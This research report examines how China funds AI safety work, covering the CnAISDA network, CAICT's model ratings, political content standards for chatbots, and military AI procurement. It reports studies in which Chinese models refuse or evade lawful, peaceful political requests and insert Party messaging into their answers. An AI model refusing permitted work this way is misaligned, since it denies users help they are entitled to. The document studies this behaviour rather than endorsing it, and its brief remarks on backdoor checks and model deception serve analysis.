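CnAISDA launched under its Chinese name on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, presented it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to his institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

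A commentator who attended side events in Paris disputed the comparison, writing in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* that CnAISDA was a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. The commentator suggested that this may show that no single Chinese institution led on AI safety and that the government had not yet settled its approach. Singer and colleagues see the loose structure as an advantage because the government didn't have to choose between rival institutions.

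### The name, the members and the ministries

The Chinese name ends in 网络 (*wangluo*), which means "network". The founders may have chosen "association" in English to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes. They also put "development" first in the Chinese name and "safety" first in the English one. On funding, "network" is the better description, because "association" suggests membership fees and accounts, and there is no sign of either.

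Tsinghua is the hub. CnAISDA's address and phone number are both at the university, and so are many of its best-known figures, including Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The other members are:

- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- two bodies under the industry ministry: CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development) and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology)

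CCID is a surprising choice because it has done little work on AI. But it coordinates more than twenty other organizations, including the semiconductor industry association, so Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support. Beijing-AISI is not listed as a member, although CnAISDA's website features Zeng as an expert.

It is less clear which ministry supports the network. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has acted as its main public spokesperson, wrote that it had government support but didn't name a ministry. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng became the first official to confirm that support in public, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo runs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, so the NDRC is a plausible sponsor. But he referred only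 to "the government", and support could mean permission to speak for China rather than money.

### What it has done since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session at the same conference, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The members also released a new version of the Chinese industry's voluntary safety commitments.

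A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes talks on automated testing of frontier models, safety benchmarks, and a "maturity model" for rating how well an organization manages AI safety. The speakers came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Yao described the testing as a Tsinghua team's work. CnAISDA says it will "continue to advance research" on testing frontier models, but no test results published in its own name have been found.

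### Who pays for it?

CnAISDA could have its own budget, rely on its members' budgets, or influence how other bodies award their money.

There is little sign that CnAISDA has a budget. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget in June 2025. They reached the same conclusion that autumn in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, adding that the network still had no Chinese-language website. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Tsinghua's account of the July dialogue mentions neither money nor staff. A few administrative salaries could easily go unnoticed in a large university's accounts, but a big research budget would be harder to miss, because it would normally lead to job advertisements, papers or calls for proposals in CnAISDA's name.

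The evidence fits much better with the members paying. The Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute organized the Paris event, and three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted the 2026 dialogue. CAICT led the work on the safety commitments. This doesn't prove who paid, since a ministry or the city could have given the hosts a grant for an event. Either way, a few meetings a year cost little compared with a research program.

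CnAISDA's influence on other funders is harder to judge. In a document for the Paris launch, its founders encouraged all countries to invest more in AI safety research, but didn't suggest an amount or a funder. The government does listen to some of its leading figures. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired a MOST advisory body that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helps choose topics for the city's grants, but it does this as the city's partner and would not need CnAISDA to do so. Their joint grant call two months after the Paris launch included nothing on alignment. If CnAISDA does influence funding, it is probably through its members' personal advice, which would not appear in an application guide.

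A funding estimate should therefore add nothing for CnAISDA itself. Its members' safety work should be counted under their own budgets, and counting it again under CnAISDA would inflate the total.

### CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance

CAICT does much of the practical testing that a government institute might do elsewhere. It has regularly updated its 2024 safety benchmark, and in July 2025 it published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* recounts:

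| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicize the results. The tests cover coding models, smartphones and development platforms, among other things. One test rates how autonomously AI writes code, which sounds more like a measure of capability than of safety.

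Some of CAICT's work is on content security. When it tested DeepSeek's R1 model with the company Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. Even if CAICT's testing budget were public, it would therefore have to be divided among several of the five classes. It is unclear whether companies pay to take part. If they do, private money covers some of the cost, and companies have a commercial reason to pay because a certificate can reassure customers.

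CAICT recruits companies through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat it runs. A group of institutions led by the NDRC founded the alliance in 2017, according to CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* reports that the industry ministry now guides the alliance and that a former vice minister chairs its strategic committee.

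The alliance is behind the safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024. Signatories promise to set up safety teams, attack their models in tests before release, protect their training data and disclose their models' limitations. The July 2025 version added commitments to take part in international dialogue and to assess how people could abuse AI in high-risk situations, but it didn't define the frontier risks it covered.

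Concordia AI counted 22 signatories after the update, the original 17 and five new ones. But AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, an original signatory, was missing from the second round, so some of the 22 may have signed only the 2024 version. The alliance has also organized separate commitments on AI agents, which 13 companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

These commitments may well increase spending on safety, but the companies have to pay for it. The commitments set no minimum budget or staff numbers. CAICT has published 43 examples of how signatories carry them out, but Concordia AI found the examples too generic to reveal much about any one company. There is also some reason to doubt that signatories will comply, because by autumn 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed a similar international pledge, first made in Seoul in 2024, had fulfilled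 it.

### Is there a national testing center?

In mid-2026, China still had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. However, several government bodies started or announced testing projects that year.

In June the market regulator and the NDRC issued guidance on measuring AI systems. It supports building national-level measurement centers and developing ways to monitor what happens inside an AI system (Su Deyue, *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, 2026). This could help with reliability and perhaps interpretability, but Su doesn't mention a budget. The guidance also covers 14 fields, including manufacturing, healthcare and transport, so any money might go mostly to ordinary product testing.

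In July a national center for industrial information security began work on a safety benchmark for large models and invited others to join, according to the technology site ITBear (2026). The benchmark addresses problems including data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). A shared benchmark is cheaper than a new institute because the participants can contribute their own staff and computers.

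Shanghai followed in September with what it calls the country's first public platform for testing the safety of generative AI. The city's information security testing center built it, overseen by the local internet regulator and economic commission. The platform checks models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, looks for deepfakes, and verifies that AI-generated material carries the required labels. It also searches software for security flaws. The Shanghai economy and information technology commission (2026) promises affordable access, especially for small firms, but gives neither prices nor the cost of the platform. Most of this testing is content security (class 4), and the platform helps companies follow existing rules rather than paying for new research.

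Standards work involves many of the same institutions. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a group on AI safety standards, and CAICT's Wei Kai is one of the vice-chairs. CnAISDA's website features both men. According to Concordia AI, the other vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency center, a police research institute and an information security evaluation center. In May 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety standards discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). This work uses a lot of paid staff time, most of which would never appear as a safety grant. CnAISDA's members might also affect spending most through standards, because a standard can oblige companies to pay for tests.

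### Comparison with the UK institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, started with a budget of £50 million a year (about $68 million), according to Singer and colleagues. That is roughly 476 million yuan, slightly more than MOST offered for the entire New Generation AI megaproject in 2022.

| | UK institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government organization | Network of eight existing institutions |
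| Budget | £50 million a year at the start | None known |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | None of its own found in 2025 |
| Model testing | Done by the institute | Done by some of the members |

A budget line lets a government institute hire its own researchers and keep them on one problem. Publishing the amount also helps the public see when it falls. Researchers in other countries can use the institute's work too. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the UK institute's testing software for its 2025 study of frontier risks.

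A network is quicker to set up and can draw on people who already do the work. Canada, France and India also chose to spread the job across existing organizations. But a network has little power to make its members put safety first. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory moved its safety researchers to a more profitable project, CnAISDA would have no money to replace them.

A budget doesn't guarantee stability either. The head of the US institute resigned soon after the change of president in January 2025, and the government renamed the institute that June. The United States had promised $11 million to the international network of institutes, but $3.8 million of it was to come through an aid agency that the new administration largely dismantled.

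Some Chinese spending on this kind of work doesn't appear under CnAISDA's name, such as the cost of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation of 18 models for its 2025 study. The UK's £50 million should therefore be compared with what CnAISDA's eight members spend on testing and safety research, but they don't publish that amount separately. Using their full budgets would be even more misleading than assuming China spends nothing, since two of the members are large universities.

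## What does the state fund to make language models follow political content rules?

Chinese rules require public chatbots to avoid political content that the state forbids, which creates demand for filters, test questions and training methods. The state funds some of this research, but the grants that are easiest to identify are small, and most pay for research on social media or for scholarly books rather than for changing how a model answers. Companies probably bear most of the cost of making their own models comply, because the rules make the service provider responsible.

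### What the rules require

The basic rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of virtues, and bans content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) from the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

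The measures exempt research that never reaches the mainland public. A university can therefore study an unfiltered model without filing it, and the measures don't require alignment researchers to build a political filter first.

TC260 turned the general duties into numbers. It published a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024, and a national standard followed. That standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It describes what a provider needs for its safety assessment:

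| Tool | Minimum size | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Weekly |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000 questions | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | Monthly |

At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the standard's 31 risks. Eight of those risks come under core socialist values, a category that includes pornography and terrorism as well as political offences. Each of the eight needs at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions, or at least 1,600 keywords and 400 questions in total. The minimums for all the risks add up to only 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, and the provider decides what the rest of the keywords and questions cover.

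The appendix containing these numbers is formally "for reference", but CEIAS reports that in practice providers must submit the 2,000 questions to get approval. The CAC also checks on companies after launch. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

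Several requirements are hard to meet with existing tools. A keyword list can't distinguish a history student's question from a call to protest, so providers need classifiers that take the whole sentence into account. Test questions go out of date, so generating new ones automatically would save a lot of work.

Refusals may be the hardest part of the standard to get right. Under it, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer everything else. The test questions that a model should answer include at least 20 on each subject, including China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A model that refused whenever a user mentioned the Party would fail this part of the test.

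The rules also make approved training data valuable. A provider must drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", filter the rest, and mix foreign data with a "reasonable" amount of domestic data. A draft companion standard on training data, which CSET translated, lists violations of core socialist values as a risk in the data too, and sets its own requirements for keywords and classifiers.

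Public money also pays for some of the work of writing these rules, through staff time at public institutions. Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a police research institute helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Two tasks on social media

Besides the tasks on protecting AI models described earlier, the 2022 guide for "cyberspace security governance" has two tasks on online content, neither of which mentions language models.

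Task 1.5 in the guide is a young-scientist project worth 2 million yuan ($290,000) on detecting false information in social networks and tracing where it came from. The methods had to work even when the team couldn't read the posts or see the whole network. The main targets were:

- detecting false information with at least 80 percent accuracy
- catching high-risk falsehoods before they reach 1 percent of the network on average, while monitoring no more than 10 percent of its accounts
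- narrowing the possible sources to 1 percent of the network
- producing at least five algorithms for "dismantling" very large networks

Dismantling a network means finding the accounts that hold it together, whose removal would stop a message from spreading. The team's software had to find these accounts within ten minutes in a network of about ten million. Narrowing the source of a message to 1 percent of those ten million accounts would still leave about 100,000 suspects.

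Task 2.19 covers recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news or video app. The team had to sort at least 3 million users of two major Chinese platforms into detailed groups, including minors, workers in "special industries" and other groups marked for close monitoring. It then had to track, in real time, what at least ten of these groups were reading and watching. The guide gives no separate budget for the task, but the program's larger tasks averaged about 17 million yuan.

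The monitoring covers both harmful information and "positive energy" (正能量), the Party's term for uplifting content that supports its message. MOST also wanted methods for both identifying and using outside interference with recommendation systems. The team had to get content in front of people who would not normally choose it, with an "exposure rate" of at least 30 percent, and to recognise content pushed in this way with at least 80 percent accuracy. The project could help a regulator find out that an app was recommending harmful videos to children, and could also help it push propaganda to people who had shown no interest in it.

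Both tasks are in class 4 (content security and political value alignment). A detector from task 1.5 might later help filter a chatbot's answers or its training data, but this was not one of the task's targets. The NSFC's December 2024 direction on value alignment and the Haidian district's topic on forbidden content relate more closely to language models.

### The National Social Science Fund

The National Social Science Fund is the main central funder for the humanities and social sciences. Its office publishes calls for applications on the Communist Party's news website. The 2024 call for annual projects requires applicants to keep to the "correct political direction". That year the fund offered 375 topics for major projects, at 600,000 to 800,000 yuan ($86,000 to $114,000) each. It planned in principle to make one award for each narrowly defined topic, according to the National Office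 for Philosophy and Social Sciences (2024). Projects that were going well could get more money after two years.

At least five topics in the 2024 and 2025 lists bear on what models say or on how algorithms affect politics.

| Year and number | Topic | Counts in the high totals for |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, no. 185 | Communication risks of generative AI and their governance | Classes 4 and 5 |
| 2024, no. 216 | Effects of AI-generated content on public opinion, and their governance | Classes 4 and 5 |
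| 2025, no. 25 | Value alignment of generative AI | Classes 1 and 4 |
| 2025, no. 224 | Effects of big data algorithms on political security, and their governance | Classes 4 and 5 |
| 2025, no. 225 | Content security risks of generative AI and their regulation | Classes 4 and 5 |

The five topics would cost 3 to 4 million yuan ($430,000 to $570,000), excluding any extra money, if the fund made one award per topic and paid the same amounts in 2025 as in 2024. The five make up less than 1 percent of the 690 topics in the two lists.

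The topic on value alignment sounds closest to frontier safety, but the title doesn't specify whose values. It appears in a mostly philosophical part of the list, just after a topic on the aesthetics of AI-generated content, so the fund was probably looking for a philosopher rather than a team that trains models. A good book on which values an AI system should follow could still help people who train models.

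Outsiders can sometimes find out who won a topic. Peking University Law School (2025) lists Topic 243 from the 2025 list, on unfair competition online, among its awards as project 25&ZD230, led by Yang Ming. The project must produce a book, a collection of papers and a research report by December 2029. A similar search could identify the winner of the value alignment topic.

Other relevant work draws on grants that a search for AI grants would miss, because their titles don't mention AI. In a 2024 article on the risks of generative AI to "ideological security", Sun Chengyu and Wang Yonggui of Nanjing Normal University recommend stronger ideological guidance, better technical support and new laws. They acknowledge funding from a major project on the decisions of a 2019 Party meeting.

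Cities also fund such work. A Sun Yat-sen University project on how algorithms could give mainstream ideology more influence was graded "excellent" in Guangzhou's 2025 list of completed projects. It falls outside class 4 because it is research on promoting a message, which wouldn't stop a model from producing a forbidden one.

The fund also supports AI research that is not ideological. Zhejiang University's 2025 awards include grants on the explainability of AI in courts, the law on deepfakes, and how to check whether language models are reliable enough for social science research.

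The sums above also leave out any spending by Party media. *People's Daily*, for example, has a state key laboratory that researches communication content and could pay for filters or training data from its core budget.

### One technique with two uses

Preference training is a common way to change how a language model answers, and it works in much the same way whether the aim is to prevent harm or to censor. A developer collects questions and has the model write two answers to each. Annotators pick the better answer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual version, the chance that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is

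P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the predicted chance is about 88 percent. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

The same training formula and software can teach a model to refuse both dangerous and political requests, and the political rules appear only in the annotators' instructions. For example, if annotators prefer a refusal both when a user asks how to make a nerve agent and when a user asks for help with a peaceful petition in Beijing, training makes both refusals more likely. The 2025 standard also treats the risks together, recommending that a model be fine-tuned on answers that annotators have labeled for safety, with labels covering all 31 risks.

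A grant for "better preference training" could therefore pay for either use. Testing the finished model can help tell them apart. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a question and checking whether the model refuses less often. A drop in refusals suggests censorship. A model that refuses for safety reasons should still refuse to give instructions for a nerve agent when no country is named, because the instructions are just as dangerous.

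### What studies of Chinese models have found

Pan and Xu asked nine language models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, while the five American models refused 0 to 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

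The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so general differences in quality can't explain all of it. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of politics better in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition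 in Chinese cities.

The models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise people and 32.6 percent of requests to express an opinion. They even refused about half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

American models had a similar but weaker pattern, refusing 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. Liu and colleagues also compared requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, with other harmful requests. They couldn't show that Chinese models were especially strict about politics, because the estimated difference of 18 points was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The study therefore provides clearer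 evidence of strictness about China than about politics in general.

However, the effects can reach questions about other countries. CEIAS put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. On the ten most sensitive topics, statements about China or the Party's positions replaced much of the answer in 24 percent of cases in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. For example, Kimi's answer to a question about how Australia sees the international order soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Party's leadership. The rate varied a lot by model and was about 14 percent for Qwen in both languages. The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, because CEIAS used another AI model to score the answers, asked each question once, and reached the models through a service that may have added its own instructions.

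Counting refusals can overstate or understate political censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models sometimes refuse because they don't recognise the politician. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models dodged 23 percent of political requests in Chinese and 2 percent in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels. An English-language test that counted only outright refusals would miss most of this evasion.

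None of these studies shows that state research money produced the behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest three possible causes that they can't separate: companies making models refuse too often because mistakes have serious consequences, ordinary safety training affecting political answers, and slanted training data. Training data can be slanted without anyone intending it. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million documents with Chinese state media content in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media, at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent.

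### Does this work help frontier safety or displace it?

Work on political content rules may also help with other kinds of AI safety. Developers could reuse content filters to block weapons instructions. To make a model follow political rules, a team also has to learn general skills, such as writing clear instructions for annotators, keeping test questions up to date and reducing unnecessary refusals. The 2025 standard also requires providers to check their models regularly for backdoors and to prepare emergency measures, which have uses well beyond politics.

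The results so far don't reflect well on those skills, though. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government but didn't try to organise anyone. When the researchers asked the same models in Chinese to classify such requests, the three that completed the task correctly classified 95 percent of them as not trying to organise anyone. The models could make this distinction, but their training or filters didn't use it. A company may choose to refuse too much and frustrate users, who can't punish it, rather than risk the CAC punishing it for a forbidden answer.

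Annotators can usually tell from the text alone whether an answer breaks a content rule, but they may not be able to tell whether it is deceptive. Methods for enforcing content rules are therefore much more likely to help prevent misuse than to help keep control of a capable system.

Political content rules may displace work on other AI risks because providers have limited attention and the rules direct it towards politics. The standard sets pass marks for forbidden content, but loss of control is not among the 31 risks it lists. Providers must update their keywords every week and their test questions every month, so they have a legal reason to assign staff to that work but no comparable reason to assign staff to work on deception by models.

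This argument is stronger for staff than for grants. If the Social Science Fund dropped all five of its topics, the money would probably go to other work in law, politics or philosophy. If task 2.19 were dropped, its budget would probably go to another cybersecurity project. Inside a company or a public testing center, however, the same engineers could test for either political content or dangerous abilities, so time spent on one reduces the time left for the other.

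## What is known about defence and national-security funding?

Individual contracts show that the Chinese military pays for some research that makes AI more reliable, but the amount is unknown. CSET researchers have studied thousands of the military's AI contracts and requests, but none of the three main studies measures the share that concerns safety or robustness. Chinese defence specialists have given clear reasons for wanting more of this work.

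### Who pays

The Central Military Commission has a Science and Technology Commission, which promotes new technology in the armed forces. Military reforms over the past decade also created an Equipment Development Department, according to CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). Equipment took more than 41 percent of the military budget in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. At that share, about $86 billion of the official 2021 budget of $209 billion would have gone to equipment. The government doesn't break down equipment spending any further, so the budget has no line for AI or AI safety.

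The Central Military Commission also controls the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the Academy of Military Sciences. Both employ researchers and award contracts to outside suppliers.

State-owned defence companies have their own institutes and laboratories. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that these institutes and laboratories won 121 AI contracts worth $132.9 million from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2023 and 2024. Universities close to the military also host defence-related laboratories. Harbin Engineering University, for example, lists a key laboratory for AI among its 59 institutes. The laboratory doesn't appear in the contract data, but it could still do military work on a core budget.

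Defence companies can also pay for basic research through the NSFC. In 2019 the defence electronics group CETC put 80 million yuan ($11.4 million) into a joint fund, according to the NSFC's *Notice on the 2019 Guide for the Enterprise Innovation Joint Fund*. Two oil companies contributed another 118 million yuan and the NSFC 49.5 million, so the companies paid four yuan for each yuan from the foundation. The fund's total does not show how much was spent on AI, because the partners come from such different industries.

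Another NSFC fund, named after the physicist Ye Qisun, officially serves the needs of industrial technology, but several of its topics sound military. The aviation industry's part of its 2024 guide includes the control of hypersonic aircraft and contests between groups of aircraft. The research on contests has to deal with incomplete information about an opponent, which is partly a robustness problem, but it aims to improve performance. The fund's 2026 guide offers about 2.6 million yuan ($370,000) per project over four years, the same as in 2024. Since the NSFC bars secret information from ordinary applications, a fund like this probably pays only for the unclassified science behind a military system.

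National defence is also one of the New Generation AI megaproject's aims, although none of the six tasks in its 2026 public guide describes a military application.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, oversee research institutions too. A police research institute helped draft the 2025 standard for generative AI, so some public money for AI security passes through the police. CSET's studies cover military procurement but not spending by the security ministries' institutes. The omitted spending could be large, because China has spent more on internal security than on defence in recent years, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

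### Why a military wants reliable AI

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) is the best summary of Chinese military writing on the subject. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to developing and using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

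One of their worries is that an enemy could deceive a system by altering what it sees, contaminating its training data, or using decoys and camouflage. A civilian image classifier mostly has to cope with accidents such as bad lighting, while a military one also faces an opponent looking for its weak points. Some authors add that a military may not know whether an enemy has already got into its networks.

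Even without an enemy's interference, an AI system may face conditions it was not trained for. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting, and experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records existed only on paper. A model trained on this data might fail in a war even if it did well in exercises.

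Commanders also have to decide when to trust AI recommendations. Several authors expect people to distrust recommendations that nobody can explain, but the articles also warn against relying on AI too much. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want AI decision aids partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. If so, it has a problem, because those same officers would have to notice when the software was wrong.

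Some authors fear that losing control of an AI system could escalate a conflict. One article warns against using AI that is hard to explain in nuclear command or early warning.

Each of these problems leads to a different kind of research, and most of it fits into the classes used for civilian grants.

| Problem | Research that could help | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy manipulates inputs or training data | Defences against manipulated inputs; detection of tampering | 3 (security of models and data) |
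| Real conditions differ from training | Learning from small samples; measuring a model's uncertainty | 2 (robustness, interpretability and reliability) |
| Commanders trust a system too little or too much | Explainability; better cooperation between people and machines | 2 |
| Nobody can test every situation | Simulation; verification; shared test standards | 2, or 3 if the tests are mock attacks |

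Testing may be the hardest of these to fix. According to the paper, tests are expensive, can be dangerous, and lack common standards. The paper calls for standard test data, dedicated facilities, and trials of whole systems as well as their parts. A drone that flies safely alone may still fail in a group if the communications or sensors it depends on are unreliable.

Whether any of this counts as AI safety is debatable. The authors link unreliable AI to civilian deaths, attacks on a military's own side and accidental escalation, which are serious harms from faults or loss of control. But robustness also makes a weapon more effective, and a weapon that works as intended still does harm. Military funding is therefore best reported separately, even when the research would fit in class 2 or 3.

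Little of it would belong in class 1 (frontier risk and alignment), because most of the systems discussed perform narrow tasks. This could change as the PLA adopts general-purpose models. In 2023 or 2024 it requested, among other things, software that combined large foundation models to analyse video, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Keeping such a system under human control would be much closer to a frontier safety problem than making a sensor more accurate is.

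Bresnick warns that the Chinese specialists who wrote the articles may not know about secret projects and may avoid criticising the military. The articles are better evidence of what these specialists find difficult than of what the PLA funds. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how the debate has changed since language models became widespread.

### What the procurement studies found

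CSET's three main studies use different documents and sort them in different ways.

| | Contracts, 2020 | Contracts, 2023–24 | Requests, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related documents | 343 | 2,857 | More than 9,000 |
| Documents with a stated value | 205 | 2,090 | Not counted |
| Average stated value | $240,000 | About $256,000 | Not calculated |
| Main way of sorting | By use | By supplier | By theme, without counts |
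| Share for safety or robustness | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

For the 2020 study, CSET started with 66,207 procurement notices published between late March and early December. It searched 18,354 public contract awards for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm" and "intelligent", and then removed contracts that had little to do with AI. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

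CSET sorted the 343 contracts into seven uses, including autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and training, with an "other" group for the rest. None of the seven is safety. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, has treated testing and verification as a separate area of autonomy research. The lack of a safety category isn't evidence that the PLA bought no safety work, because a contract for testing self-driving vehicles could have been counted under autonomous vehicles. CSET later released the raw data, including the contract titles, which anyone could use to recount the contracts by subject.

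The same study estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or 1.9 percent of its $86 billion equipment budget. The estimate is rough because it treats AI's share of contracts as its share of spending, and the public AI contracts were small. Earlier CSET work estimated that China spent at most about $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research in 2018. Both figures cover AI for every purpose, so neither is an estimate of safety spending.

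McFaul and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with stated values totalled $535.5 million. To find out who supplies the PLA, they divided the winners into state-owned companies, research institutions and companies that don't report state ownership. They did not count contracts by subject, but they quote some contract titles related to reliability.

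The clearest example is a contract that Beijing Jiaotong University won for a module to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning and an environment for verifying it. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, often in a simulation, and it may act just as decisively in a situation it never practised. A common way to catch this is to train several copies separately and compare their choices. Agreement among copies of a drone's landing software gives an operator some reason to trust it, and the drone can hand control back to a person when they disagree. The contract's title doesn't specify a method, but McFaul and colleagues think the work was probably meant to help assess how robust certain systems are.

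It is harder to tell from other titles whether the work includes safety research. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones, which might help test how easily the drones' targeting systems make mistakes. Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $700,000 for the "design and verification" of an algorithm whose purpose is withheld from the title. Verification could be most of that project or only a final check. The same university received about $167,000 for a decision system that combines people and machines, which could involve research on trust or only improvements to the control panel.

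Even if safety work made up only a small share of the contracts, it would matter for a national estimate. One percent of their stated value is about $5.4 million (37 million yuan), slightly more than the NSFC set aside for its whole December 2024 call on data science and AI. But a handful of titles is too few to determine whether the share is 0.1 percent or several percent.

Probasco and colleagues looked at what the PLA asked for in the same two years. They did not count requests by technique or task because some lacked detail and others covered several tasks. They also left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles and training for later studies, though reliability matters a great deal in robots and vehicles.

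Some of the requests they describe are about resisting deception. One was for four models to detect fake images and videos of people, along with three sets of test data. Another was for facial recognition with "anti-spoofing" features, which stop an intruder from fooling the camera with a photograph, for example. The facial recognition request is class 3 work, but the request for detection models is mainly about recognising false information. The PLA also asked for tools to produce fakes.

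Most requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. That is long enough to adapt an existing detector or build a prototype, but too short for most basic research on why models fail. NUDT's own staff, or researchers with a four-year NSFC grant, would be a more natural choice for that work. A request doesn't always lead to a purchase, and Probasco and colleagues can't tell which requests led to systems that the PLA adopted.

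CSET has continued to use these documents, but not to study safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) used them to study the PLA's interest in American computing power.

### What the notices miss

About a quarter of the procurement notices in CSET's 2020 collection were confidential or secret, and CSET's researchers think the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. A company that does well in an open competition may also be invited later to bid privately on contracts that are hidden from the public.

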